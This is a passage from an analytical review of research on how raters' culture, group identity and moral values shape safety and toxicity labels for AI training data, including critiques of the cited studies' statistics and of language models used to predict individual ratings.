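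S_q = H_q × (1 − H_r) × (1 − H_s) × …

An item counts as culturally sensitive if one quadrant's score exceeds 0.5.

One comment in D3 called something disgusting and asked how many more decades the Roman Catholic Church would need to wise up. None of the 8 raters in the secular, self-expression quadrant found it offensive, while all 5 in the traditional, self-expression quadrant did. For the secular group, the distribution is Beta(1, 9), and the probability of an unsafe majority is 0.5⁹, or about 0.002. For the traditional group, the distribution is Beta(6, 1), and the probability is 1 − 0.5⁶, or about 0.984. The score is 0.984 × 0.998, or about 0.98.

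Only 0.07% of D3's items are this clear, with scores above 0.95. An item can pass the 0.5 threshold on much weaker evidence. If two of three raters in one quadrant call it unsafe and none of three in another do, the probabilities are about 0.69 and 0.06, and the score is 0.64. If one rater in the second quadrant also calls it unsafe, the score falls to 0.47, below the threshold.

At a threshold of 0.5, the rate was 13.9% in DIVE, 13.1% in DICES-990, 11.1% in CREHate, 10.9% in D3 and 3.0% in the much smaller Severity dataset. NLPositionality had only nine usable items. The average across all six datasets was about 10%, and it fell to about 3% at a threshold of 0.7 and 0.4% at 0.9.

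In their conclusion, Saakyan and colleagues describe the 10% as a share of unsafe items, but they calculated it from all items with enough raters in at least two quadrants. Some items must also have been flagged by chance. If two quadrants had three raters each and every rater had a 50% chance of calling an item unsafe, the procedure would flag about 22% of such items even though the quadrants didn't differ. Most items had more raters and less evenly split opinions, so the real share flagged by chance should be smaller. It could be estimated by shuffling the raters among the quadrants and running the procedure again.

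On the other hand, the score leaves out some texts that a narrow pool of raters would miss. If three quadrants find a text unsafe and the fourth does not, the text doesn't count as sensitive, but a developer who recruited only from the fourth quadrant would mark it safe. The 10% is best read as a rough estimate of how often only one quadrant finds a text unsafe, and it depends on who was in each dataset.

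The traditional, survival quadrant was most often the one that differed from the others, accounting for 289 of the 485 sensitive items in D3 and 85 of the 123 in DIVE. DICES-990 contains 990 chatbot conversations, each rated by about 52 people from the United States and India. A majority of Indian raters probably considered 223 of the conversations unsafe, compared with 127 for American raters. With only two countries, however, the data cannot separate the effect of traditional values from that of any other difference between Indian and American raters.

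Some of these disagreements fit the map's dimensions, such as the one over the comment about the Church. Another is over a CREHate post that congratulated Uganda on fighting homosexuality. In the secular, self-expression quadrant, 11 of 15 raters found it harmful, compared with 1 of 5 in the secular, survival quadrant. In other cases, the team saw no obvious link between the item and a quadrant's values. A high score identifies the people who object, but their reasons remain a guess.

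Recruiting raters from every quadrant is expensive, so the team tested whether language models could replace them. They trained two fairly small models, DeBERTa-Large and Gemma-3-4B, on the quadrants' verdicts for items from D3, CREHate and DICES-990. They also gave two commercial models, Gemini-3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, a description of the value dimensions and asked them to answer as a rater from each quadrant would. All four models did better on CREHate and DICES-990 than a rule that always answers "unsafe". On D3, the only one of these datasets with all four quadrants, they did not reliably beat that rule, and for two quadrants they only matched it or did worse. The commercial models were small and set to low reasoning effort, so larger models might do better.

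The trained models were a little more useful for finding items to send to human raters. Gemma reached an F1 score of 0.72 at separating culturally sensitive items from items that every quadrant considered safe, while labeling every item "sensitive" would have scored 0.67. (F1 combines how many of the sensitive items a model finds with how many of its "sensitive" labels are correct.) Models trained on D3 also failed to identify sensitive items in the other datasets, so a developer would first need human ratings of similar material.

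### Raters from the group under discussion

Researchers can divide raters by country of origin, but for toxicity, many care more about whether a rater belongs to the group a comment is about. Group members may recognise a coded insult that outsiders miss, or see that a word outsiders find shocking is harmless among friends.

*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) compared three pools of American raters aged 18 to 35. One pool identified as African American, one as LGBTQ and the control pool as neither. All three judged the same 25,500 news comments, a third of which mentioned African Americans and a third LGBTQ people. Each comment received five ratings from each pool.

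The pools gave similar toxicity ratings on average. The control pool's odds of choosing a more toxic rating were 0.957 times those of the LGBTQ pool and did not differ significantly from those of the African American pool. The gaps were larger for some kinds of harm. African American raters' odds of seeing a threat were 1.4 times those of the control pool, but they were slightly less likely than the control pool to see an insult. The regression did not estimate how harshly each individual rater judges, so its very small p-values probably overstate the evidence that another set of raters would show the same gaps.

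Pools with similar overall averages can still disagree about particular comments. On about 12% of comments, the average toxicity rating of each specialised pool differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. These differences went in both directions and largely cancelled out. Of the comments with gaps this large, 71% mentioned one of the two groups, compared with about half of the comments on which the pools' averages matched exactly. But two thirds of all the comments were chosen to mention one of the groups, so 71% is only slightly above the overall share. The company that supplied the raters had screened all three pools with a test that counted some answers as correct, which may have removed people whose views differed most.

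*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) matched raters to posts more closely. It used 2,520 machine-written statements about eight groups, including Asians, Muslims and women, and added versions with GPT-4o-written comments before and after the statement. In total, 828 American raters judged 6,822 posts. Each post got three ratings from members of the group it concerned (ingroup raters) and three from other people (outgroup raters).

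Outgroup raters gave lower toxicity scores than ingroup raters to content about Asians, but higher scores to content about Black people, LGBTQ people and women, a pattern that an overall average would have hidden. Suvarna and colleagues suggest that Americans may have become more alert to offence against some groups, so that outsiders overestimate the harm. Goyal and colleagues found a similar difference in the comments on which their control and African American pools disagreed most. The control pool rated 7.2% of these comments toxic, compared with 4.5% for the African American pool. Those comments covered all topics, however, so the comparison is only suggestive.

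Ingroup and outgroup raters disagreed on 27.5% of the posts in ModelCitizens. With only three raters on each side, chance could produce many such disagreements, and the study's significance tests did not separate the effect of individual raters from that of group membership. For particular groups, the gaps run in a consistent direction, which is better evidence of a real difference than the 27.5% figure.

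The form also asked whether a post would be toxic to the group it targeted. Ingroup raters could consult their own reactions, while outgroup raters had to predict someone else's. A man who rates a post about women as more toxic than women do may share their standards but misjudge their feelings, so the difference in ratings doesn't show that outsiders care more or less about offence. Ingroup raters are better placed to answer this question, and Suvarna and colleagues treat their labels as correct. In Coyne's terms, this uses ingroup judgements as evidence about a community.

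Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, asked raters how harmful they found a prompt and the image a model had generated from it, and how harmful others would find the pair. Their dataset, DIVE, covers 1,000 such pairs, each with 20 to 30 or so ratings. They recruited 637 raters, with about the same number in each of 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity.

When raters reported their own reactions, a Black rater gave a higher score than a White rater with a probability of 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no tendency either way. For women compared with men, the probability was 0.55. When raters judged other people's reactions, the figures fell to 0.53 and 0.52. Raters from different groups apparently have fairly similar ideas of what others find harmful, even where their own reactions differ. A developer who asks raters whether other people would find something offensive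 will therefore record less of the difference between groups than one who asks whether the raters find it offensive themselves.

The team also measured whether members of a group agreed with one another more than with outsiders. They divided agreement within a group by agreement between the group and everyone else, so a ratio above 1 indicates a shared point of view. The ratio was 1.12 for Black raters, about 1.3 for Black millennials and about 1.4 for Black members of Generation Z. No other group's ratio remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The ratio was 0.98 for men and 0.97 for Generation X. Many demographic groups evidently do not have a common view of harm, so a rater recruited to represent "men" or "people over 44" does not represent a distinct group view on this measure.

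To test how such differences affect labels, Rastogi and colleagues repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from all other raters. Of the 450 pairs that concerned bias, the South Asian, Latino and Black groups would each have flagged 24 to 28 (around 6%) that the remaining raters would probably have passed. The share would probably be lower in ordinary material, because the researchers deliberately chose images on which earlier raters were split. They also prompted a small version of Gemma to rate as a member of each group would, but its scores correlated only weakly with that group's actual ratings, at about 0.23.

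### Country as a stand-in for culture

The datasets that Saakyan and colleagues analysed recorded raters' countries but not which culture they felt they belonged to. A common objection is that country is a poor substitute for culture, because a country contains many cultures and harmful content may depend on local meanings that people elsewhere in the country don't share. A map that gives each nation one position can also encourage the belief that a culture determines what its members think, and can stigmatise poorer countries. Assuming that a person matches their national average is called the ecological fallacy.

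The team accept much of this criticism. They call the two dimensions reductionist and point out that a quadrant can combine very different places, such as the Confucian countries and Orthodox Europe. The World Values Survey also leaves out some countries, so they had to drop PRISM raters born in Jamaica, Sri Lanka and Malawi, among others. They defend using country as a "necessary pragmatic starting point". Earlier research found that individual moral values predict safety labels better than broad demographics do, but measuring those values for every rater takes more effort than asking where they were born.

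Some evidence suggests that where people grew up affects their ratings. In PRISM, zones based on country of birth explained the ratings slightly better than zones based on current residence. In DIVE, birthplace had a significant effect and nationality did not. The effect of birthplace could come from language, schooling or religion as much as from the values on the map.

Their appendix reports a more direct test. If zones matter because of the values that the map measures, each country's scores on the map's two dimensions should predict ratings about as well as the zones do. In DIVE and Severity, the scores did at least as well. In D3, they predicted ratings, but clearly less well than zones did. In PRISM, zones had a significant effect but the scores had none, however the team entered them. The differences between zones in D3 and PRISM must therefore involve something besides the two value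 dimensions. This might be another part of culture, the kind of people platforms recruit in each place or, in PRISM, the topics raters chose.

The scores are national averages, even where they predict well, so a secular rater from a religious country receives the same score as a devout one. Only information about the raters themselves can show whether their own values explain their judgements. D3 includes some of this information, from a moral questionnaire given to its raters.

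## Questionnaires on raters' attitudes and moral values

Several studies have paired ratings with a questionnaire, as D3 did. Each rater judges a set of items and also completes a scale, a group of statements about one belief. Raters mark how far they agree with each statement, usually from 1 to 5. Researchers reverse the answers to statements that express the opposite view, then average all the answers into one score. A scale counts as validated if earlier research has shown that answers to its statements are consistent with one another and that it relates to other measures as expected.

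These scores can help explain why two groups differ. If conservatives find a post less racist than liberals do, it might be because they care more about free speech, hold a different view of racial inequality, or judge everything more leniently. If valuing free speech more is the whole explanation, conservatives and liberals with the same free-speech score should give the post similar ratings. If a gap remains, something else must contribute to it.

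### Seven attitudes and three kinds of post

In an early study of this kind, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, measured seven attitudes among American raters:

- support for the freedom to say offensive things
- belief that hate speech harms its targets
- racist beliefs, measured by the Modern Racism Scale, which includes the statement that discrimination is no longer a problem in the United States
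- traditionalism, such as respect for elders and customs
- language purism, the belief that there is a correct way to use English
- empathy
- altruism, measured by how much a person values equality and social justice

The main study used only 15 posts, which all 641 raters scored for offensiveness and racism before completing the scales. Five posts expressed anti-Black views, five were ordinary remarks in African American English (a group of dialects common among Black Americans), and five contained swearwords that weren't aimed at any group. The table gives the correlations between raters' scores on each scale and their average rating for each kind of post. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. A dash marks a correlation that was not statistically significant.

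| Rater's score | Anti-Black posts rated racist | African American English posts rated racist | Swearing rated offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 | – |
| Harm of hate speech | 0.53 | – | – |
| Free offensive speech | −0.47 | – | – |
| Altruism | 0.44 | – | – |
| Empathy | 0.29 | – | – |
| Traditionalism | −0.24 | – | 0.25 |
| Language purism | −0.17 | – | 0.11 |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.17 |

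Traditionalists were more lenient than other raters towards anti-Black posts and stricter about swearing. A model that gives each rater a single level of severity would not capture this, because the two tendencies partly cancel out. Recruiting more traditionalists would make a dataset stricter about some content and more lenient about other content.

The correlation between racist beliefs and racism ratings also changed direction between anti-Black posts and posts in African American English. The two measures shared about 33% of their variation (the square of the correlation) for anti-Black posts, but only 0.8% for posts in African American English. No attitude was significantly related to how offensive raters found the African American English posts. Sap and colleagues had expected white raters to judge the dialect more harshly than Black raters did, but found no significant difference.

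A second study, closer to ordinary dataset work, had 173 raters label 571 posts, with six ratings per post. Many of the posts also contained swearwords or slurs. Raters with more racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower scores for racism (regression coefficient −0.185). Conservatives gave posts in African American English higher scores for both offensiveness (0.143) and racism (0.206). The link with conservatism was stronger for posts containing a slur that some Black speakers have reclaimed (0.465). These coefficients can't be compared directly with the correlations in the table. Together, the two studies give good evidence that raters' attitudes affect which anti-Black posts they label racist, and weaker evidence that attitudes affect how they label posts in African American English.

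### Tracing a political gap to a belief

The seven attitudes overlap a great deal. In the main study, racist beliefs correlated at 0.70 with conservative politics and at −0.71 with the belief that hate speech does harm. Sap and colleagues tested each attitude separately, so the table can't show which of them lies behind the ratings. However, their published correlations are enough for a rough check using the partial correlation, which estimates how closely x and y are related among people with the same score on z:

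r(xy, holding z fixed) = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

When racist beliefs are held fixed, the correlation between conservative politics and the racism ratings of anti-Black posts shrinks from −0.44 to about −0.06. When politics is held fixed instead, the correlation between racist beliefs and ratings only shrinks from −0.57 to about −0.41. So conservatives and liberals with similar beliefs about race seem to have rated these posts almost alike, and most of the political gap can be traced to those beliefs.

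This result is less informative than it looks because the scale and the posts overlap in much of their content. One post's writer asks why there is no white history month, and another complains of getting no government benefits for being white. The scale includes the statement that racial minorities have gained more economically than they deserve. A rater who agrees with that statement is unlikely to call the similar posts racist, so the correlation partly measures whether people call their own opinions racist. Raters also completed the scales after judging the posts, so some may have adjusted their answers to match their ratings.

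Racist beliefs and support for offensive speech are attitudes towards particular things. Altruism and traditionalism are closer to values, because raters reported how important each principle was as a guide in their lives. The attitudes closest to the posts' subject correlated most strongly with the ratings, but they explain the ratings less deeply because people can hold the same attitude for different reasons. Someone may believe that minorities have received too much because they value self-reliance, feel loyal to their own group, or are misinformed about incomes.

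### Moral foundations in 21 countries

Moral foundations theory attempts to describe the broader standards behind such attitudes. It holds that people everywhere share a few basic moral intuitions but give them different weight. Researchers also use the foundations to label texts, but the Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures people. Its second version, the MFQ-2, has 36 statements on six foundations:

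- Care: avoiding emotional and physical harm to others
- Equality: equal treatment and equal outcomes
- Proportionality: reward according to merit or contribution
- Authority: deference to legitimate authorities and tradition
- Loyalty: cooperation within one's group and competition with others
- Purity: avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination

Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, analysed answers to this questionnaire from D3's 4,309 raters. They grouped the raters' 21 countries into eight regions. Each rater had judged the offensiveness of 35 online comments and five test items on a five-point scale starting at 0. Average ratings were highest in the Arab countries (1.19) and lowest in Oceania and the Sinosphere (China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam), both at 0.80.

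Half of the raters got a one-sentence definition of extremely offensive language as very rude or vulgar language used to insult a person or group. The other half relied on their own idea of offensiveness. Regional differences were clear in both halves, but somewhat larger without the definition (F = 18.95, against 15.22 with it, where a higher F means stronger evidence that the regions differ). A short definition also did little to make raters apply a common standard in Röttger's experiment.

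To find out whether moral values accounted for the regional differences, Davani and colleagues used mediation analysis. This divides the effect of region on ratings into a direct part and a part that passes through a moral foundation:

total effect = direct effect + (effect of region on the foundation × effect of the foundation on ratings)

Scores on all six moral foundations differed between regions, but only Care and Purity significantly mediated the effect of region on ratings. The estimates were small, at −0.034 for Care and −0.007 for Purity. The minus signs are hard to interpret because the study gives a single estimate for each foundation across all eight regions, without specifying which regions it compares. Region still had an effect on ratings after the analysis controlled for either foundation.

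A second analysis, which is easier to interpret, split each rater's Care score into their country's average and their own distance from that average. A rater one point above the national average for Care gave ratings 0.14 points higher. For Purity, the difference was 0.05 points. Both results are highly significant but small compared with the ordinary differences in severity between raters. A full point is also a large difference in Care, because most people score high on it. The estimate implies that if two regions differed by half a point on Care, their ratings would differ by 0.07 points, while the largest gap between regions was 0.39.

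The coefficient for a country's average Care score was larger, at 0.27, but not significant (p = 0.087). Twenty-one countries are too few to estimate it well, so the result doesn't rule out an effect of living among people who value Care.

In the same study, individual differences accounted for 39.5% of the variation in ratings, country for 2.9% and region for 0.7%. Saakyan and colleagues modelled the same data and attributed a smaller share to individuals, though still far more than to places. The questionnaire was meant to explain part of this individual variation. Two of the foundations it measures were related to the ratings, but most of the variation remained unexplained.

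### Six moral clusters

People hold these values in combination, so testing one foundation at a time could miss a shared outlook. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024), who introduced the dataset in *D3CODE*, grouped raters with similar scores across all the foundations into six clusters. They used k-means, which places each person in the cluster whose average profile is closest to their own. They chose six because more clusters improved the fit only slightly.

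The clusters were spread unevenly across the regions. Members of one cluster agreed most with all six foundations, and most of them came from the Indian cultural sphere (India and Singapore), Sub-Saharan Africa and the Arab countries. Members of the smallest cluster agreed least with most of the foundations and came mainly from Western Europe, Oceania and the Sinosphere.

If moral profile determined what people find offensive, members of a cluster should agree with one another more than with outsiders. The paper tested this with the same kind of ratio that Rastogi and colleagues used, which exceeds 1 when members do agree more with one another. One cluster had a ratio of 1.46, higher than any region's. The text describes its members as scoring low on every foundation, although a figure caption lists it among both the high and the low clusters. Four other clusters had ratios between 0.97 and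 1.05. The cluster that agreed least with the foundations had a ratio of 0.75, so its members agreed with one another less than with outsiders.

For most raters, living in the same region was a better sign of a shared view of offensiveness than having similar moral scores. The ratio was 1.36 for Sub-Saharan Africa, 1.31 for North America and 1.22 for Western Europe, and all three remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Region must reflect something that the questionnaire does not measure, such as local norms of politeness or familiarity with the groups that the comments mention.

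### Traits and kinds of harm

The differences among Sap's raters went in opposite directions for different kinds of post. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PLURIHARMS*, looked for such patterns in requests to an AI assistant, which covered a wider range of content. They had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 prompts, from harmless to clearly harmful. From these, they selected 150 prompts, mostly near the middle of the range, where they expected people to disagree.

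The researchers recruited 100 Americans, who each rated how harmful all 150 prompts were from 0 to 100, imagining that the assistant gave a helpful and accurate answer. Before rating the prompts, the participants answered 60 questions, which yielded 21 psychological measures, including ten Schwartz values, five moral foundations from an older questionnaire and four aspects of empathy. The researchers also had ten demographic measures.

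Because many of the psychological measures overlapped, Li and colleagues reduced them to three factors. The first contrasts power and authority with universalism and benevolence. The second combines concern for others with openness to ideas, and the third contrasts tradition with pleasure and stimulation. They call these factors "weakly interpretable".

Demographic and psychological traits together accounted for 2.3% of the variation in ratings. This rose to 6.9% when the model also included combinations of traits, such as political leaning together with experience of online abuse. However, that model used 24 predictors to describe 100 people. Even 24 random numbers per person would on average account for about a quarter of the differences between people's mean ratings, so chance may explain some of the increase.

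Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved crime or self-harm, accounted for 27.3%. These features can explain why one prompt gets higher ratings than another, but only differences between raters, including how they respond to a particular kind of harm, can explain why two people disagree about the same prompt.

The paper's main claim about disagreement concerns this last possibility. It reports 21 significant interactions between raters' traits and prompt content. Raters who leaned more towards power and authority gave more weight to sexual content (coefficient 0.036) and less to harm to children (−0.033). More liberal raters gave more weight to harm to children (0.032), although they rated the prompts as less harmful overall. White raters and heterosexual raters also gave more weight to harm to children (0.034 each).

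All of these coefficients are tiny. When a rater's score on the power and authority factor and a prompt's sexual content are both one standard deviation above average, the predicted rating is 0.036 standard deviations higher than the separate effects predict. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 30 points, the difference would be about one point out of 100. A model with both traits and prompt features accounted for about 30% of the variation, compared with 27.3% for prompt features alone.

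The p-values also make the evidence for these interactions look stronger than it is. With 13 traits and more than 60 prompt features, there were over 800 possible pairs, and some would look significant by chance. The model also had no term for individual raters, so one person's unusual reaction to a topic could count many times. Li and colleagues' argument that disagreement emerges from structured interactions between raters and harms is plausible, but these interactions explain very little of the disagreement in their data. Sap's study provides better evidence that the same value can affect judgements of different content in opposite ways. Its correlations for traditionalism were −0.24 for anti-Black posts and 0.25 for swearing.

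### Whether a scale means the same in every country

Comparing scores across countries assumes that people with the same moral views would give the same answers wherever they live. This assumption clearly fails for the Modern Racism Scale outside the United States, because its questions are about American conditions. The MFQ-2 is better suited to such comparisons. Davani and colleagues chose it for *D3CODE* because it had been developed and validated across cultures, but they report no test of whether it worked the same way in their 21 national samples.

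Some people tend to agree with any statement or choose the upper end of any scale. They would score high on all six foundations and also rate more comments as offensive, so foundation scores would correlate with offensiveness ratings even if people's morals had no influence on how they rated. The cluster that agreed with everything could contain people with strong moral convictions, people who readily tick "agree", or both.

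Another result in *D3CODE* suggests that such habits do vary. Raters could mark a comment as one they didn't understand, and those in North America, Oceania and Western Europe did so for about 6% of comments, compared with about 2% in the Sinosphere and Sub-Saharan Africa. All the comments were in English, so Americans and Australians are unlikely to have understood them less well than raters in China or Vietnam. They were probably more willing to say they didn't understand.

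Researchers can reduce this problem by subtracting a person's average answer from each of their scores, which leaves only their priorities. Li and colleagues did this for the Schwartz values but not for the moral foundations. However, the correction hides the difference between someone who cares deeply about all six foundations and someone who cares little about any of them.

The link between values and ratings also varied by region. Higher Care and Purity scores went with higher offensiveness ratings in most places, especially the Arab countries, but with lower ratings in the Sinosphere. Davani and colleagues attribute this reversal to the Chinese sample, which gave unusually low ratings and included an unusually large number of people aged 30 to 50. Without China, the mediation estimates grew to −0.043 for Care and −0.015 for Purity. Care may mean something different in China, or the survey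 company may have recruited an unusual group of people there. Either way, a developer couldn't safely use a relationship found in Egypt to predict how Chinese raters would judge a comment.

Everyone in D3 reported a high level of English, so many countries' samples probably overrepresent educated people with international contacts. If these people's values differ less across countries than their compatriots' values do, the study will underestimate how much moral values contribute to regional differences.

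### The cost of asking

The direct cost is modest. In PluriHarms, the 60 questions and 150 ratings took a median of 65 minutes at $15 an hour, or about $16 per rater. Sap and colleagues paid raters $4.33 for their full survey. They recommend that dataset makers collect scores with a short form like the one in their second study and publish them with the data. That form kept only the statement from each scale that had best predicted toxicity ratings in the first study, so it is good at predicting ratings but not necessarily a fair measure of each belief as a whole.

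Finding enough raters is harder. Questionnaire scores vary between people, so collecting more ratings from the same people adds little. With 30 raters, about the size of Anthropic's select group, a correlation must exceed roughly 0.36 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Anthropic could have detected a relationship as strong as the one between racist beliefs and ratings of anti-Black posts, but would probably have missed the weaker relationships between traditionalism and ratings. Developers who rely on a few dozen regular raters can use a questionnaire to describe them, but can learn little from it about which values influenced the labels.

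Raters may also not answer honestly when the questions come from the company that pays them. If that company screens raters by how often they agree with its own researchers, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, they have good reason to give the answers it would like. They would have little reason to hide an unpopular view about race or religion in an anonymous academic survey.

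## How well background and inferred values predict one person's ratings

Two groups can differ clearly on average even when knowing a person's group barely helps predict that person's rating. Suppose 1,000 raters under 40 and 1,000 over 40 judge the same comment, and 55% of the younger raters call it toxic, compared with 45% of the older ones. A gap this large would very rarely arise by chance in samples of this size. But guessing "toxic" for every younger rater and "not toxic" for every older one would be right only 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

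For another comment, 70% of one age group and 60% of the other might call it toxic. The gap is just as wide, but most people in both groups call the comment toxic, so the best guess is "toxic" for everyone. That guess is right 65% of the time whether or not we know a rater's age.

Concluding from the first comment that "younger people find this toxic" is an ecological fallacy, and the conclusion is wrong for 45% of younger people. Group membership can still shift the odds a little, but how much that helps depends on what else a developer knows about the rater. For example, age may help predict a stranger's ratings but add nothing when the developer already has the rater's last twenty judgements.

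### Groups as a guide to individuals

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether knowing raters' demographic groups improves predictions of their ratings when some of their other ratings are already available. They used toxicity labels from 5,002 Americans, each of whom had judged at least 20 online comments. Their baseline model had a shared part that processed the comment and a small separate layer for each rater that learned how that person rates. A second version added a layer for each demographic group, such as everyone aged 25 to 34. Extra layers might improve predictions just by making the model larger, so they also built a version with raters randomly shuffled among the groups.

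The three versions performed almost identically. For women, the F1 score (averaged over toxic and non-toxic labels) was 62.23 for the baseline, 62.25 with the real groups and 62.41 with the shuffled ones. For men, the scores were 68.00, 67.66 and 67.63. None of the differences was statistically significant, whether the team grouped raters by gender, age, education or sexual orientation.

In this experiment, a group label added little to predictions based on about 22 judgements by the same person. The label may still help with a rater whose judgements are unknown, and Orlikowski and colleagues accept that it can serve as a starting estimate. They also expect groups to matter more if the comments are about the raters' own groups, as many were in the studies that compared ingroup and outgroup raters.

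In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) also tested predictions for strangers. They combined five datasets, for a total of 147,297 judgements by 2,614 Americans on the offensiveness, politeness, sentiment or intimacy of messages and the safety of chatbot conversations. They trained Llama 3 8B, a fairly small language model, to predict each judgement. Some versions received only the text. Others also received a line above it with the rater's age, gender, race and education, an arbitrary number such as "unique identifier 72", or both.

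When the model was tested on new texts with familiar raters, demographics improved its predictions a little on all five tasks. The arbitrary number improved them much more, and adding demographics to the number didn't improve them substantially further. When the raters were new, demographics gave almost no improvement over the text alone. If the model had learned how older women or young graduates tend to rate, demographics should have helped it predict the ratings of new members of those groups.

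The small gain for familiar raters came mainly from people with a unique combination of attributes. If only one rater in a dataset is a Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, those four facts identify her as an ID number would, and the model can learn her personal habits. For raters who shared a common combination with many others, adding demographics did not consistently improve predictions. A developer who tests a model only on familiar raters could therefore wrongly conclude that it has learned how groups rate when it has learned the habits of individuals.

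By contrast, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) had earlier found that demographics improved predictions of individual ratings, while rater identifiers made them worse than predictions from the text alone. Orlikowski and colleagues do not resolve the conflict, but suggest that the datasets and model designs may explain it. Their data also lacked raters' politics and religion, which could matter more than age or education for some judgements.

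Raters' reactions to a particular post predict their ratings of it better than their background or general values do. *Who and What?* (2026) analysed toxicity ratings on three splits of the data and found only two rater characteristics that had a consistent effect in all three, which were how comfortable the rater was with seeing the post and how strongly they thought it should be removed. No demographic attribute, general attitude or moral foundation was as consistent. However, a person who wants a post removed has almost called it toxic already, so these answers restate the judgement more than they explain it.

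A rater's past comments on similar matters avoid some of this circularity. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) tests how well Reddit users' statements about themselves predict their verdicts on other people's behaviour. Demographic statements predicted the verdicts better than any other kind of statement, but five of the user's own comments on similar matters predicted them better still. Giving the model many or all of the user's posts made its predictions worse.

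### Describing a rater in a prompt

Another method, demographic prompting, requires no training. The developer tells a language model that the rater is, say, a religious woman of 60 and asks how such a person would judge the text. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) tested five open models on five datasets, using every combination of the attributes each dataset recorded. The toxicity data recorded eight attributes. They measured agreement with the human ratings using a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses.

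| Model | No attributes | Best combination | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.230 | 0.271 (importance of religion) | 0.231 |
| Llama | 0.275 | 0.299 (LGBTQ status, race) | 0.258 |
| Qwen | 0.157 | 0.294 (age, LGBTQ status, importance of religion) | 0.240 |
| Mistral | 0.276 | 0.323 (LGBTQ status, politics) | 0.271 |
| DeepSeek | 0.100 | None beat the prompt without attributes | 0.072 |

Kamruzzaman and colleagues conclude that agreement is highest when the prompt includes one to three attributes and falls when it includes all eight. They measure this drop from the best small set. Compared with including no attributes, including all eight raised Qwen's agreement considerably and left Gemma's unchanged. Using the best small set as the baseline also favours small sets, because eight attributes yield 92 combinations of one to three but only one of all eight, and the highest of 92 scores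 is partly due to luck. Choosing the combination on half of the ratings and scoring it on the other half would remove this advantage.

When the researchers added attributes, they also changed the question, from asking the model to rate the text to asking how a certain kind of person would rate it. That change alone might explain part of Qwen's gain, and prompts with shuffled attributes, like the shuffled groups of 2023, could show how much.

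Demographic prompting did more harm on other tasks. Four of the five models judged politeness best when the prompt gave no attributes, and adding race cut Llama's agreement from 0.349 to 0.252. None of 25 correlations between how strongly an attribute predicted the human ratings and how much it helped a model was statistically significant. However, each correlation covered only five to nine attributes, so it could have revealed only a very strong relationship. These models had 3 to 12 billion parameters, and much larger ones might use the same descriptions better.

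### Value profiles

Demographic prompting relies on whatever a model has learned about groups. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, instead describe each rater using that person's own judgements. They randomly split a rater's past ratings into two parts and give one part to a language model, the encoder, which writes a value profile, a description of the values that would explain those ratings. If a rater accepted crude jokes but flagged remarks about immigrants, the profile might describe someone who tolerates profanity and objects to stereotypes.

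A second language model, the decoder, receives the profile and an item from the other part of the ratings. It gives a probability for each possible answer, and the researchers compare these probabilities with the rater's answer. They trained the decoder but not the encoder, to keep the profiles in ordinary, readable English. They also kept half of the raters out of training, so the decoder couldn't have memorised the people they tested it on.

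To measure how much a description tells the decoder, the team used the test loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the decoder gave to the rater's actual answer. They trained one decoder with the description and another without it. The usable information in the description is the drop in loss:

information = average of [−ln p(answer | item)] − average of [−ln p(answer | item, description)]

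Suppose a decoder gives "toxic" a probability of 0.65 without a profile and 0.20 with a profile that describes the rater as tolerant of profanity. If the rater answers "not toxic", the profile lowers the loss from −ln 0.35, or 1.05, to −ln 0.80, or 0.22. If the rater answers "toxic", the profile raises the loss from 0.43 to 1.61. A profile therefore reduces the average loss only if it improves predictions often enough to offset the cases where it makes them worse.

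The measure can also detect a small shift in the odds that leaves the best guess unchanged. For the comment that 70% of younger and 60% of older raters called toxic, knowing a rater's age lowers the average loss from about 0.647 to 0.642.

The researchers compared three descriptions of each rater: past ratings, the profile the encoder wrote from them, and all available demographics. Past ratings contained the most information, and profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro preserved over 70% of it in the four largest datasets. Demographics usually added a small and statistically insignificant amount of information. The exception was OpinionQA, a set of American survey questions, where political affiliation predicted answers so well that demographics contained more information than profiles did. Profiles and demographics together generally predicted best, so each must have contained information the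 other lacked.

The 70% is a share of the information the decoder could extract from past ratings, not of all the variation between people. If past ratings reduced the loss from 0.90 to 0.80, a profile that preserved 70% of that information would reduce it to 0.83, leaving most of the uncertainty about the next rating.

In ValuePrism, one of the four datasets, each "rater" was a written value, right or duty rather than a person, so the evidence about human raters comes from the other three: OpinionQA, a set of hate-speech labels, and the chatbot safety ratings in DICES. PRISM was the only dataset in the study in which people chose between chatbot answers. After processing, it had about 8,000 choices, too few for a precise comparison, so the case for value profiles is weakest for the kind of data that developers use in RLHF.

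### Two groups or eight

Sorensen and colleagues also asked how many different profiles a dataset needs. They searched 100 candidate profiles for the small set that gave the lowest loss when each rater was matched to the best-fitting profile in it. They then used some of each new rater's ratings to assign that person a profile from the set, and predicted the remaining ratings.

With two profiles, this method preserved 60% of the usable information in DICES and 51% in OpinionQA. With eight profiles, it predicted about as well as giving each person their own profile. It preserved a smaller share in the hate-speech data and ValuePrism, but still at least 20%.

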